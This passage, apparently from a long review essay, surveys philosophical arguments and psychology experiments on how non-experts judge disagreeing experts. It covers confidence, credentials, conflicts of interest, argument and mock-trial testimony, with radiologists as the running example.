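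Followers add evidence if they are more likely to agree with the leader when the leader is right. They may have gathered their own evidence, or they may have checked the leader's reasoning and been ready to reject it. Barnett describes a student who copies a classmate's answers but catches half of the classmate's mistakes. If the third radiologist checks the second's report this well, agreement doubles the odds that the second is right. The first radiologist's chance of being right then falls from 69% to 53%, whereas a fully independent third opinion that agreed with the second would have reduced it to 28%.

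Goldman concludes that a smaller group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on one another. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that a novice who knows of no connection between two experts may assume there is none. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have very often been influenced by the same third person.

Two experts can also count as one when they use the same method, even if neither influenced the other. In another of Barnett's cases, one person sexes chickens by their head movements, and millions of others do it by their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions call a chicken male and the one person calls it female, an onlooker should think each answer equally likely.

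Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with a weather forecaster whose followers may know little about the weather but be good judges of forecasters. A listener who learns that sensible people rely on this forecaster has a new reason to do so too, because the news can change how reliable the listener should think the forecaster is. Goldman had treated that reliability as fixed.

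Coady calls this ability to recognise experts "meta-expertise". Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists relied on the findings of a few colleagues, they would be well placed to know which colleagues deserved that trust.

The radiologist example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the patient thinks the second radiologist is equally likely to be good, meaning right on 95% of scans, or mediocre, meaning right on 65%. She then expects the second radiologist to be right on 80% of scans. She learns that a doctor she trusts relies on this radiologist, and that this doctor would rely on 90% of good radiologists but only 30% of mediocre ones. Her estimate should rise to 87.5%, and the chance that the first radiologist is right when the two disagree falls from 69% to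 56%.

But if she already knew for certain that the second radiologist was right on 80% of scans, she would learn nothing new from the doctor's trust. So Coady's reply matters most when records are missing, as they usually are. It also requires a kind of independence, since ten doctors who each assessed the radiologist add more evidence than ten who followed the first one's recommendation. Coady accepts something like this. He defends going by the number of experts on each side only with qualifications, and he draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people who decide one after another follow earlier choices instead of their own evidence.

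Barnett's account settles much of the dispute. On his view, a second opinion counts to the extent that the novice could not have predicted it from the first. If a student decides to copy a classmate because he judges her reliable, that judgment is evidence for her answers. Once the novice knows about the judgment, the copied answer adds no further evidence. Goldman is therefore right about the copied answer, but Coady is also right that the decision to copy can be informative.

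### A yardstick for novices' scores

Weatherson (2021) observes in *Mixing Expert Opinion* that how to combine two experts' opinions depends on how the experts are related. Choosing between the experts depends less on that relationship. If radiologists with accuracies of 90% and 80% never misread the same scan, they disagree on 30 scans out of 100, and the better one is right on 20 of those. If they sometimes misread the same scan, the better one is right in a larger share of their disagreements. A patient who always sides with the better radiologist will therefore be right in at least two-thirds of the disputes, provided the two accuracy records come from the same kinds of scans.

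Experiments can compare novices' scores with the score they would get by always choosing the expert with the better record. If that baseline is above 60%, novices who hear the experts argue and choose correctly 60% of the time would have done better to ignore the arguments and look up the records. If the experts are equally accurate, the baseline is 50%, so a higher score must come from something other than the records, such as the arguments or the way the experts present them. The baseline is also 50% when organisers assign the sides by lot.

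The formula also gives plausible results for the referred scans described earlier. If the specialist centre were right on 95% of scans and the local hospitals on 80%, the centre would be right in 83% of their disputes, close to the 82% found using the pathologists' diagnoses. Researchers who know the right answers don't need to assume independence. They can count how often the more accurate expert was right when the experts disagreed, as Jiang and colleagues did for their AI advisers.

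## Choosing by confidence, credentials and other outward signs

A patient seldom knows how often each of two radiologists has been right. She may choose the one who sounds surer, has a more relevant post or agrees with her own first guess. Many experiments have tested how people respond to such outward signs when they have little or no argument to judge. A few measured accuracy, but most measured only trust.

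### The confidence heuristic

In Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and thought he or she knew more. In the third, they also thought this adviser had been right more often. Price and Stone called the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more the confidence heuristic. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), people make this assumption even when it isn't true.

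These experiments measured which adviser people preferred, and preferring the overconfident one need not lead to more wrong choices. Suppose two advisers expect the same stocks to rise, and 70% of those stocks do rise, but one adviser gives each stock a 70% chance and the other gives it 95%. A client will pick the same stocks by following either adviser, but a client who believes the second will probably bet too much on them.

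The advantage of confidence can disappear once people see a confident person make a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, asked people to judge two witnesses to a car accident. According to The Psychologist, a British magazine, people at first found the confident witness more credible, but favoured the less confident one after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. This is reasonable, because a witness who was sure and wrong may be wrong the next time they are sure, while the other at least knew they might be mistaken.

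Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, reconciled the two findings by varying what people could learn about an adviser. Participants, mostly students, guessed people's weights from photographs. A fictional adviser, either about 95% or about 30% confident, was right about all five photographs or wrong about all five. When participants learned each time whether the adviser had been right, they rated confident but wrong advisers the least credible. The adviser's accuracy strongly affected how far they moved their guesses towards the advice, and confidence had no significant effect. Without feedback, participants moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's answer and 60% towards an unsure one's. Whether the advice was right made no difference, since they had no way to tell.

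A third group could buy feedback with the lottery tickets they were earning. Of those with an unsure adviser, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Confidence can therefore discourage people from looking for the evidence that would expose an overconfident adviser. A patient with two conflicting reports is usually like the participants who had no feedback, because she has to choose before anyone knows which report is right.

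Some people are warier of confidence than others. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers consider moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappeared when the situation involved little uncertainty.

### Does confidence reflect knowledge?

Following the more confident person makes sense if people who know more are usually more confident. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* with pairs of students who talked to each other. In the first experiment, each pair tried to identify a suspect among nine photographs. Each partner had a police-style computer-made likeness that the other could not see. One closely resembled the suspect, and the other didn't closely resemble anyone. Each partner earned 40p if both chose the right person,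 20p if both chose the same wrong person and nothing if they chose differently, so neither could gain by misleading the other.

In an earlier test, people working alone chose the right face 73% of the time with a good likeness and 7% of the time with a poor one. After a conversation of up to two minutes, the partner with the good likeness was right 66% of the time and the partner with the poor one 60%. The conversation helped the partner with the poor likeness far more than it hurt the other. These figures measure accuracy, but the people who worked alone were not the people who had the conversations.

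Two further experiments used an easier task, in which partners decided which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. Again one partner had much better evidence, and that partner was more confident on average. Pairs settled on the answer that the better evidence favoured in 86% of trials in one experiment and 85% in the other. But these figures include trials in which the partners agreed from the start, since a partner who was only guessing would have chosen the same shape as the other about half the time. When the partners disagreed, the better-informed one might have prevailed as little as 70% of the time.

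In the last experiment, some pairs talked face to face and others typed messages from separate rooms. The results were nearly the same, so tone of voice and facial expression probably mattered little. Suggesting an answer first may have mattered more. The better-informed partner did so in 73% of trials, and partners who went first more often also persuaded more often, even when their evidence was poor. Dominant people were also more persuasive than others when they had poor evidence, but personality made no significant difference when the evidence was good.

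These pairs show that confidence can carry information between honest people, but the experimenters had made one partner much better informed than the other. Two specialists reading the same scan have the same evidence, and one may sound surer only because of temperament.

### Following the more confident of two people

Confidence might help a patient choose between two radiologists with equally good records, because it can show which of them is more likely to be right about this particular scan. Their records only show how accurate they are on average.

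Suppose each radiologist recognises half of all growths as a kind they know well. They are right about 90% of the growths they recognise, guess at the others, and say honestly which they are doing. Each is then right on 70% of scans. If whether one recognises a growth has nothing to do with whether the other does, 100 scans divide as follows:

- Both recognise the growth on 25 scans. Following either gives 22.5 right answers on average.
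- Only one recognises it on 50 scans. Following that one gives 45 right answers.
- Neither recognises it on 25 scans. Following either gives 12.5 right answers.

If the patient follows the more confident radiologist, and tosses a coin when they are equally confident, she is right on 80 scans out of 100. Each radiologist alone is right on 70. The two disagree on 42 of the scans, and she is right on 31 of those, or 74%.

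Bahrami and colleagues (2010) found a gain of this kind in a test of eyesight. In the procedure described in *Joint perceptual decision-making*, two people saw two displays of striped patches, each for less than a tenth of a second. One display included a patch with slightly stronger contrast than the rest. Each person said separately which display it was, and if they disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer. When partners had similar ability, their joint answers were better than those of the more accurate partner, which *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* attributes to the way partners combine their information. But if one partner was much better at the task, the pair did worse than that partner would have done alone.

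*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) showed that the partners do not need to talk. In the first study, 38 people did the same task alone and rated their confidence in each answer. Koriat then paired them on paper and took the more confident partner's answer to each question. This beat the better partner in 18 of the 19 pairs. Adding a third person raised accuracy from 69.9% to 71.9%. The table gives the results for pairs, along with those of a later study in which people compared line lengths or shape areas.

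| Questions | Better partner | Following the more confident | Following the less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd patch | 67.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Lines and shapes, where most people were right | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.2% |
| Lines and shapes, where most people were wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

These percentages include questions on which the partners agreed, where the rule makes no difference. If the partners' errors in the first study were independent, they disagreed on about 44% of questions, and in those disputes the more confident partner was right about 56% of the time and the better partner about 51%. So confidence helped, but much less than in the example of the radiologists.

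The rule also requires the two people to answer somewhat independently. Koriat asked some participants the same questions again a week later and took each person's more confident answer to each question. On questions that most people got right, this raised accuracy only from 81.2% to 82.5%, because people tended to repeat their earlier answers.

The two people must also mean the same thing by "90% sure". Koriat adjusted the ratings so that habitually confident people would not dominate, although the unadjusted ratings from the first study gave the same pattern. A patient who has heard each radiologist only once cannot make that adjustment. The problem is worse when one person is less able but just as confident. In *Does interaction matter?*, Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014) found that following the more confident partner worked as well as discussion for people of nearly equal reliability,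 but worse for people of unequal reliability. Partners who could talk took account of how believable each other's confidence was.

### When most people are confidently wrong

On questions that most people got wrong (last row of the table), following the more confident partner was worse than always following either one of them. Partners' answers in this study were almost uncorrelated, which implies that the more confident partner was right in roughly a third of disputes on these questions and about 61% on the others.

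Koriat gives two examples from an earlier study. The more confident of two people is more likely to be right when they disagree about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, but more likely to be wrong when they disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney.

Koriat's explanation is that people answer such questions by bringing a few clues to mind, and feel confident if the clues agree. Most people draw on much the same clues. Suppose 70% of the clues about Australia's capital point to Sydney, perhaps because it is large and famous, and the rest point to Canberra. If each person thinks of three clues at random and goes with the majority, about 78% will answer Sydney. All three clues will have agreed for 44% of those people, but for only 12.5% of those who answer Canberra. Those who answer wrongly are therefore more confident on average, even though everyone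 is honest and nobody is boastful. Confidence of this kind shows how popular an answer is likely to be, so it is a good sign of truth only when the popular answer is right.

A novice usually cannot tell whether a question is misleading. Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist quoted in *The Psychologist*, asked whether any cues could identify such questions in advance. Koriat thinks an onlooker who cannot tell will generally still gain by following confidence, since most people are right on most everyday questions. But when mistakes have serious consequences, the pattern of errors matters more than average accuracy. Koriat's *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015) calls the effect amplification, because pooling judgments by confidence makes good ones better and bad ones worse. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026), Koriat's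 studies show that pairs keep relying on confidence even when it misleads them.

Koriat's participants were not experts, and radiologists presumably get fewer questions wrong as a group than the public does, but the same thing could still happen among them. If a rare tumour looks like a common harmless growth, most radiologists may be misled by the same clues, and when two disagree, the one who correctly reports a tumour may well be the less certain.

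### Advisers who agree with the public

A novice who knows only two advisers' answers can still compare them with their own guess. Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023), in *‘Identify the Expert’*, tested how well this works with 600 people in England and Wales. Each person answered ten two-option economics questions and saw the answers of two computerised advisers. The Expert always gave the answer that academic economists agreed on. The Populist always gave the most popular answer in a survey of 120 members of the public, which was right on four questions. Participants knew how both advisers worked but not which was which. They then picked one to answer the questions for them, earning £3.15 for picking the Expert and £1.05 for the Populist.

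This study measured how accurately people chose between advisers, and they did worse than chance. In the first group of 200, only 32.5% picked the Expert. Leaving out ties, 85% picked whichever adviser had agreed with them more often. If everyone had picked the adviser who agreed with them less often, at least 61% would have chosen the Expert, because 122 people had more answers in common with the Populist.

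The design gave the Populist an advantage, because wherever the two advisers differed, the Populist gave the answer that most people believed. Alysandratos and colleagues calculated which adviser each participant should have chosen if their confidence in their own answers had been justified. For only 28.5% of participants, that was the Expert. The participants' main mistake was therefore overconfidence in their own answers. On one question, average confidence was over 80% but fewer than 30% of participants were right, much as with the capital of Australia.

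The second group also learned how many questions they had answered correctly, which was usually enough to identify the Expert with certainty. Someone who got four right must have agreed with the Expert exactly four times, so if one adviser agreed with them four times and the other eight times, the first was the Expert. Yet only 42% of this group picked the Expert. To test whether pride was the problem, the third group saw another person's answers and score instead of their own. Only 34% of them picked the Expert, and most chose the adviser who agreed more often with the answers they saw, so pride does not seem to explain the result.

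Knowing the limits of one's knowledge may help a little, as the difference between the first two groups suggests. A related study by Meyers and colleagues measured changes in belief rather than accuracy. PsyPost's *Exposing gaps in knowledge makes people more receptive to expert opinion* reports that after people tried and failed to explain how a helicopter takes off, they revised their views on economic issues more towards economists' opinions than towards the public's.

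The Populist chose answers without regard to their truth, but participants saw only the answers, and an honest adviser who shared the public's misconceptions would have given the same ones. A patient could make the same mistake if she found a reassuring report more plausible because it matched her own hunch. Two radiologists are less likely to differ in this systematic way, since neither chooses a diagnosis by asking what patients would guess. The result applies most directly to disputes in which common sense favours the wrong side.

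### Credentials and politics

People notice credentials when they have little else to go on. In the second study of Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker's *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise* (2026), 498 people read short biographies of fictional experts on six topics, from nutrition to police brutality. The researchers varied each detail independently. More time spent studying the topic raised trust by 0.54 standard deviations, a relevant degree by 0.53 and recognition from other scientists by 0.41. Weaker signs of knowledge raised it less, by 0.16 for personal experience, 0.11 for a degree from a famous university and 0.09 for a public following.

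One favourable detail about an expert also improved people's impression of the other details. Participants who read that an expert had a relevant degree tended to think the expert had studied the topic for longer, regardless of how long the biography said. A patient who treats a radiologist's title, experience and reputation as three separate reasons to trust the radiologist may therefore be counting one of them several times.

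The third study also varied the expert's opinion. Its 1,776 participants read about a researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. The researcher had either a medical degree and long experience or a mechanical engineering degree and less experience, and supported abortion rights, opposed them or gave no opinion. Agreeing with the participant affected trust more than twice as much as qualifications did. Participants gave an average trust rating of 5.05 to a less qualified researcher who agreed with them and 4.01 to a well-qualified one who disagreed. Supporters and opponents of abortion rights showed this preference about equally.

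Participants also thought that researchers who shared their political views had studied the topic for longer and had more relevant training. In the first study, people who listed what makes someone an expert had not rated political views as especially important, which suggests that they underestimate how much political agreement affects their judgment of credentials, or prefer not to admit it.

These results don't show that participants trusted the wrong person, because they judged one researcher at a time and there was no right answer to compare with their ratings. Abortion is also partly a moral question, so a medical degree is less relevant to it than to a scan. The second study is probably the better guide to most medical disputes, and it suggests that patients would give reasonable weight to relevant training.

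### Conflicts of interest

Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, studied something closer to a disagreement between two experts. Participants read 16 short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another called it debatable without giving a reason. The study varied whether the objector worked in the relevant field and whether they had a stake in the dispute. For example, the objector to one claim worked for a producer of weight-loss pills in one version and for a university in another.

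The researchers ran the experiment with 105 Australian students, 110 people from many countries and 105 other Australians. In all three groups, participants trusted the first scientist less, and believed the claim less, when the objector had relevant expertise. The effect was modest. Among the students, average trust in the first scientist was 5.8 out of 10 when the objector was a specialist and 6.5 when the objector came from another field. In each group, participants who scored higher on a test of scientific knowledge or reasoning gave more weight to the objector's expertise.

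A conflict of interest had a small effect on the students and no significant overall effect on either of the other groups. At least some people noticed the conflict, since participants in the third experiment gave objectors with a conflict an average rating of 4.0, compared with 5.0 for those without one. They trusted the conflicted objector less, but this did not make them believe the original claim more. Goldman's advice to look at the experts' interests requires both steps, and most participants did not take the second. The study did not score beliefs as right or wrong, so it does not show how much this reduced their accuracy.

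### How people explain expert disputes

The signs people look for probably depend on why they think the experts disagree. Someone who suspects incompetence has a reason to compare credentials, and someone who suspects bias has a reason to ask who pays the experts. Someone who thinks the subject is too uncertain may see no point in choosing between them.

Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, asked Americans to rate possible causes of real scientific disputes, including those over dark matter, marijuana and sea-level rise. The answers of 605 people fell into three groups:

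- differences in the scientists' methods and competence
- their interests and values
- the complexity and uncertainty of the subject

People did not separate methods from competence as explanations for why experts disagree. Scientists see these as very different, because two competent researchers can reach opposite results by using different methods. A layperson who treats them as one may take an ordinary disagreement over methods as a sign of incompetence. People also did not separate personal gain from values, so they may not distinguish an expert whose employer rewards a particular answer from one whose outlook makes that answer seem more plausible.

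On average, people rated all three kinds of cause as operating between "sometimes" and "often". A second survey, of 373 people, used disputes about dietary salt and nanotechnology to examine what influenced these ratings. In the salt dispute, people with less trust in science were more likely to blame interests and values. Conservatives and people inclined to believe conspiracy theories trusted science less, and so tended indirectly towards the same explanation. Knowledge of science had no consistent effect. People who knew more were less likely to blame complexity for the salt dispute, but somewhat more likely to blame it for the nanotechnology dispute. Dieckmann and Johnson concluded that attitudes and worldviews influence these explanations more than knowledge and skill do.

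Features of the dispute matter too. In German studies that Dieckmann and Johnson review, people were more likely to suspect the researchers' motives when one worked in industry and the other at a university. That is a sensible response to a visible difference. But when two honest radiologists from the same hospital disagree, a patient who distrusts doctors may look for a hidden motive and overlook the possibility that one of them made a mistake.

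## Experiments in which novices hear the reasons

A patient who learns little from two radiologists' manner and credentials can ask each to explain their reading of her scan. Their explanations might help even if she couldn't have read the scan herself, because recognising a good answer is often easier than finding one. Researchers have tested this idea mostly with puzzles and mathematics questions, which have undisputed answers, so that they can measure accuracy as well as trust.

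### Demonstrability

A problem is demonstrable if someone who has solved it can show other people that the solution is right. The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis gave four conditions for this in 1986:

- The people involved share a system of concepts, such as arithmetic.
- They have enough information to solve the problem, which they would not have with one equation and two unknowns.
- Those who cannot solve it know enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes it.
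- The person who has solved it has the ability, motivation and time to explain the solution to the others.

Simple arithmetic usually meets all four conditions, while questions of taste fail the first. When the conditions hold, one person with the right answer can usually persuade a whole group, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) cites an experiment in which 10 to 20% of people solved a logic puzzle alone, but 70 to 80% solved it when they discussed it in small groups.

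People also seem to trust an answer more if it is of a kind that someone could check, even when they can't check it themselves. Hoffmann, Chesney and colleagues, in *Demonstrability, Difficulty and Persuasion*, had student advisers answer questions about pairs of pictures and then try to persuade clients to bet on their answers. The advisers had to say which picture had more black in it, which landmark was in a given country, or which face the public had rated more attractive. The clients knew the question but never saw the pictures. Advisers persuaded them more easily when the answer was more demonstrable. The experiment measured persuasion, so it does not show that the clients bet more wisely.

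### Arguments against confidence

A group might adopt the right answer only because the person who has it sounds surest. To separate the effect of confidence from the effect of reasons, Trouche and colleagues used a puzzle about three people. Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one?

The answer is yes, though most people reply that it cannot be determined because they haven't been told whether Linda is married. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is not. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Few people think of trying both cases, but almost anyone can check them once someone else points them out.

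In the main experiment, 19 people solved the puzzle and 166 gave the usual wrong answer. Each then read another participant's argument for the opposite answer, without being told how confident its writer had been. Of the 166, 65 (39%) switched to the right answer, and 62 of those could explain why it was right. None of the 19 switched to the wrong answer. People who had been surer of their wrong answer were about as likely to switch as those who had been less sure. In Trouche and colleagues' experiment with short arithmetic puzzles, participants gave up a wrong answer in 18 of 40 cases and a right answer in none of 35.

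The wording of the argument did not explain its success. In another version, the question was whether a married person was looking at another married person, which cannot be determined. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly changed their mind after reading the old arguments.

In a further version, 55 people read an argument for each answer, which is closer to hearing two experts. Only 5 of them had solved the puzzle, and 21 of the other 50 changed their minds. If all 21 chose the right answer, 47% ended up with it, up from 9%. Tossing a coin between the two arguments would have worked equally well. These people were not novices in the sense used here, because most already had an answer they trusted. Someone who knows she cannot answer might weigh the two arguments more evenly.

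Confidence had a better chance to influence people when they talked face to face. Among Swiss students who discussed the puzzle in groups, the share of right answers rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 of the groups analysed, at least one member had already solved it. All 11 adopted the right answer, including four in which the most confident member had started with a wrong one. Trouche and colleagues left out a group that did not share the concepts the puzzle takes for granted. It rejected the right answer on the grounds that some people, such as widowers, may not be clearly married or unmarried.

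Ten-year-olds did nearly as well on two arithmetic problems, where the right answer prevailed in 14 of the 15 groups in which someone had found it. It prevailed in only 8 of 13 such groups on a third problem, about how much a collector makes if he buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He spends €140 and receives €160, so he makes €20. Many people say €10, because buying the stamp back for €80 after selling it for €70 looks like a loss that cancels his first gain. Trouche and colleagues suspect that children who had added up the sums correctly could not explain what was wrong with this reasoning. A novice may therefore need to hear where the mistaken expert went wrong as well as why the other is right.

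Other researchers have found that confidence plays a larger role. In a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek, pairs answered easy mathematics questions. When the more confident partner was wrong, 7 pairs out of 12 adopted the wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues point out that in multiple-choice tests some people are right by luck and so have no good argument to offer.

Showing people an answer without the reasons achieves much less. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the right answer to a counterintuitive puzzle spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. People also saw only answers in the experiment with the Expert and the Populist, and most chose the wrong adviser. That experiment's questions were about economics,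 though, and are harder to settle by argument than a puzzle is.

### Two advisers who know the answer

People in these discussion groups all wanted the right answer. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion seems to help when people have common incentives but disagree. In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) studied a less favourable case, in which one of two advisers profits from the listener's mistakes.

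Their 324 participants, who were university students, answered two-option mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. They had 60 seconds for each question, earned 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and could leave a question blank. A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenters picked two participants at random before each question and showed them the right answer. One of these advisers earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every listener who did not. The other adviser's payments were the reverse. Listeners knew that one adviser was paid to help them, but not which one.

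In the simplest condition, each adviser just named an answer, true or false. Overall, listeners did not do significantly better than people who worked alone. The advice did help when both advisers told the truth, and listeners earned an estimated 25 cents more per question in these cases than in the others. They apparently assumed that two matching statements were true, and they were nearly always right, because both advisers lied about the same question only twice. In the other cases, the advisers nearly always contradicted each other, and listeners earned about as much as people who worked alone.

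In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) then compared listeners whose SAT mathematics scores were above and below the median. They also compared easy and hard questions, counting a question as hard if fewer than half of the people working alone answered it correctly. The table gives estimated earnings in cents per question. Adding 50 to a figure gives the approximate percentage of right answers, with a blank counted as half right. The estimates come from a statistical model, so a few slightly exceed the possible maximum of 50.

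| Condition | Weaker listeners | Stronger listeners | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Bare statements | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| $15 penalty for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| $5 penalty | 34 | 34 | 50 | 34 |
| $1 penalty | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Statements always checked | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| Statements checked half the time | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
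| Reasons, free to give | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Reasons, $1 each time | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |

A $15 penalty makes lying unprofitable. With the usual 11 listeners, the hostile adviser could gain at most $5.50 by misleading them all, for a net loss of at least $9.50 after the penalty. Telling the truth could cost that adviser at most $5.50. Lying can still be profitable under a $1 penalty, but that penalty made advisers more truthful by about as much as the $15 penalty did. Weaker listeners then did almost as well as stronger ones.

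**Verification.** In these conditions, which Boudreau and McCubbins compare to cross-examination, the experimenters replaced false statements with the right answer before they reached listeners. Even when the experimenters replaced every false statement, listeners earned well under 50 cents. Some had been bored, made mistakes or wanted to see what would happen if they behaved oddly. When the experimenters also fined advisers $1 or $2 for each lie, both groups of listeners earned 35 to 38 cents, which is probably close to the practical maximum.

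When the experimenters checked only half the time and did not fine liars, advisers were no more truthful than before, and listeners lost money on hard questions. Perhaps the chance of a check led listeners to trust unchecked lies. But with a $1 fine added, listeners earned more on hard questions than on easy ones (43 cents versus 35). This odd result suggests that the figures for individual conditions are imprecise.

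In the condition with reasons, each adviser could recommend an answer and give a reason for it up to three times, responding to the other. Advisers could write their own reasons or choose from a list of correct and incorrect ones. Listeners then read the whole exchange. The friendly adviser always told the truth and the hostile one always lied, so they disagreed on every question. In the 2008 analysis, listeners earned about 14 to 16 cents more per question than those who received contradictory statements without reasons, which corresponds to roughly 15 percentage points of accuracy.

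Both weaker and stronger listeners gained from hearing reasons, but there is little sign that the weaker ones caught up. The estimated gap between them was 7 cents when reasons were free, the same as among people working alone, and 11 cents when reasons cost $1. Boudreau and McCubbins concluded that reasons closed the gap because it was no longer statistically significant, but it lost significance only because the estimates were less precise. "Weaker" is relative here, since some of these students had done better than 87% of people who took the test.

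Reasons helped listeners less on hard questions, where they most needed help. Listeners earned 12 cents on hard questions, equivalent to about 62% right, compared with about 95% right on easy ones. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that most listeners could not follow the reasons, or that the exchanges turned into accusations of lying.

### What carries over to sincere experts

The penalties for lying worked by removing disagreements. Both advisers knew the right answer, so once they had reason to be honest, they said the same thing and listeners only had to believe them. A fine for lying would not change the reports of two radiologists who sincerely disagree, because both are already saying what they believe. The penalty conditions do show that people will rely on experts who have no motive to mislead them, even on questions they could not answer alone. That willingness helps a patient whose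 radiologists agree. A penalty for being wrong might make a sincere expert more careful, but Boudreau and McCubbins penalised only lies, and no adviser in their experiments had to work out the answer.

The exchanges of reasons are more relevant, because listeners had to choose between two conflicting cases, but one adviser was defending an answer they knew to be false. A liar has to invent a bad reason or pick one from a list, whereas a sincerely mistaken expert gives the reason that misled them, which may easily mislead a novice too. The argument that the stamp collector made only €10 is one such reason. But a sincere expert who hears a good objection may notice the mistake and withdraw, which the advisers could not do. Boudreau and McCubbins's listeners could therefore have been more or less accurate than novices would be with sincere experts.

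A greater difficulty is that a listener can check these answers in about a minute. Hearing reasons can even make people less accurate when they lack the concepts they need. Trouche and colleagues discuss a 1993 experiment by Levin and Druyan in which schoolchildren did worse on a physics problem after talking it over. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation, which the children had presumably not learned. The arguments for the wrong answer may have seemed sensible to them.

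Most disputes between experts are more like that physics problem than like the puzzle about Linda, because they depend on what Goldman calls esoteric statements. A patient can see the ragged edge that a radiologist points to, but she cannot quickly check how often growths with such edges are malignant, or whether the other radiologist has a good reason to think this one is an exception.

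## Mock trials with sound and flawed expert testimony

A juror can understand an expert's claim that a chemical causes cancer in rats but may not know whether the experiment behind it was any good. Psychologists study how well people judge such evidence by staging mock trials. Volunteers read, hear or watch the same trial, except for a few details that the researchers vary, such as the quality of an expert's study. In a sound version, the expert might compare rats that received the chemical with a control group of similar rats that did not. A flawed version has no control group, so the study can't show whether the rats would have developed tumours anyway.

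Much of this research responds to the US Supreme Court's 1993 ruling in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, which required judges to keep unreliable science out of trials. The Court expected that cross-examination, contrary evidence and instructions about the burden of proof would limit the effect on jurors of any that was admitted. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera describes how she and others tested that expectation. Earlier experiments had mostly tested whether expert testimony changed verdicts, and it did. The new experiments tested whether good testimony changed verdicts more than bad testimony did.

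### Sensitivity and scepticism

A safeguard such as cross-examination may increase jurors' sensitivity, so that they believe sound testimony more than flawed testimony by a wider margin, or it may only make them sceptical, so that they believe both less. The table shows the difference with invented numbers.

| | Jurors who believe a sound study | Jurors who believe a flawed study | Jurors who choose the right expert |
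|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| Safeguard that adds scepticism | 50% | 40% | 55% |
| Safeguard that adds sensitivity | 75% | 35% | 70% |

The last column assumes that one expert has a sound study and is right, while the other has a flawed one. It also assumes that each juror judges the two studies separately, sides with the expert they believe, and tosses a coin if they believe both or neither. The chance of choosing the right expert is then 50% plus half the gap between the first two columns. Scepticism leaves that gap unchanged, so it doesn't help a juror choose between two experts.

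Researchers who tested only the flawed study would count both safeguards as successes, because belief in the study falls from 60% to 40% with one and to 35% with the other. They also need to test the sound version to see whether either safeguard reduces belief in good evidence.

Brian Cutler and colleagues applied this distinction to experts who explain to jurors why eyewitnesses make mistakes. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a review of 12 pre-1995 experiments on such testimony. In 10 of them, the expert made jurors more sceptical of eyewitnesses. The reviewers could check for sensitivity in eight experiments, and it had increased in only two.

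### Which flaws jurors notice

McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) tested three flaws on members of the public who were eligible for jury service. In their trial, about sexual harassment at work, an expert described an experiment in which men looked at either sexualised or ordinary advertisements and a woman then interviewed them. Some jurors read about a sound experiment, and others read about one of these:

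- **No control group.** All the men saw sexualised advertisements.
- **A confound.** One woman interviewed the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and another interviewed the rest, so the men may have been reacting to the interviewer.
- **Possible experimenter bias.** The interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, and this could have affected how she treated him or what she noticed.

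Jurors rated the evidence and the expert lower than in the sound version only when the control group was missing. None of the flaws changed their verdicts. Kovera's own summary of several such studies is more pessimistic and includes missing control groups among the flaws that jurors failed to recognise. Perhaps a missing control group is easier to notice because the description mentions only one group of men. A juror has to ask what else differed between two groups to notice the confound.

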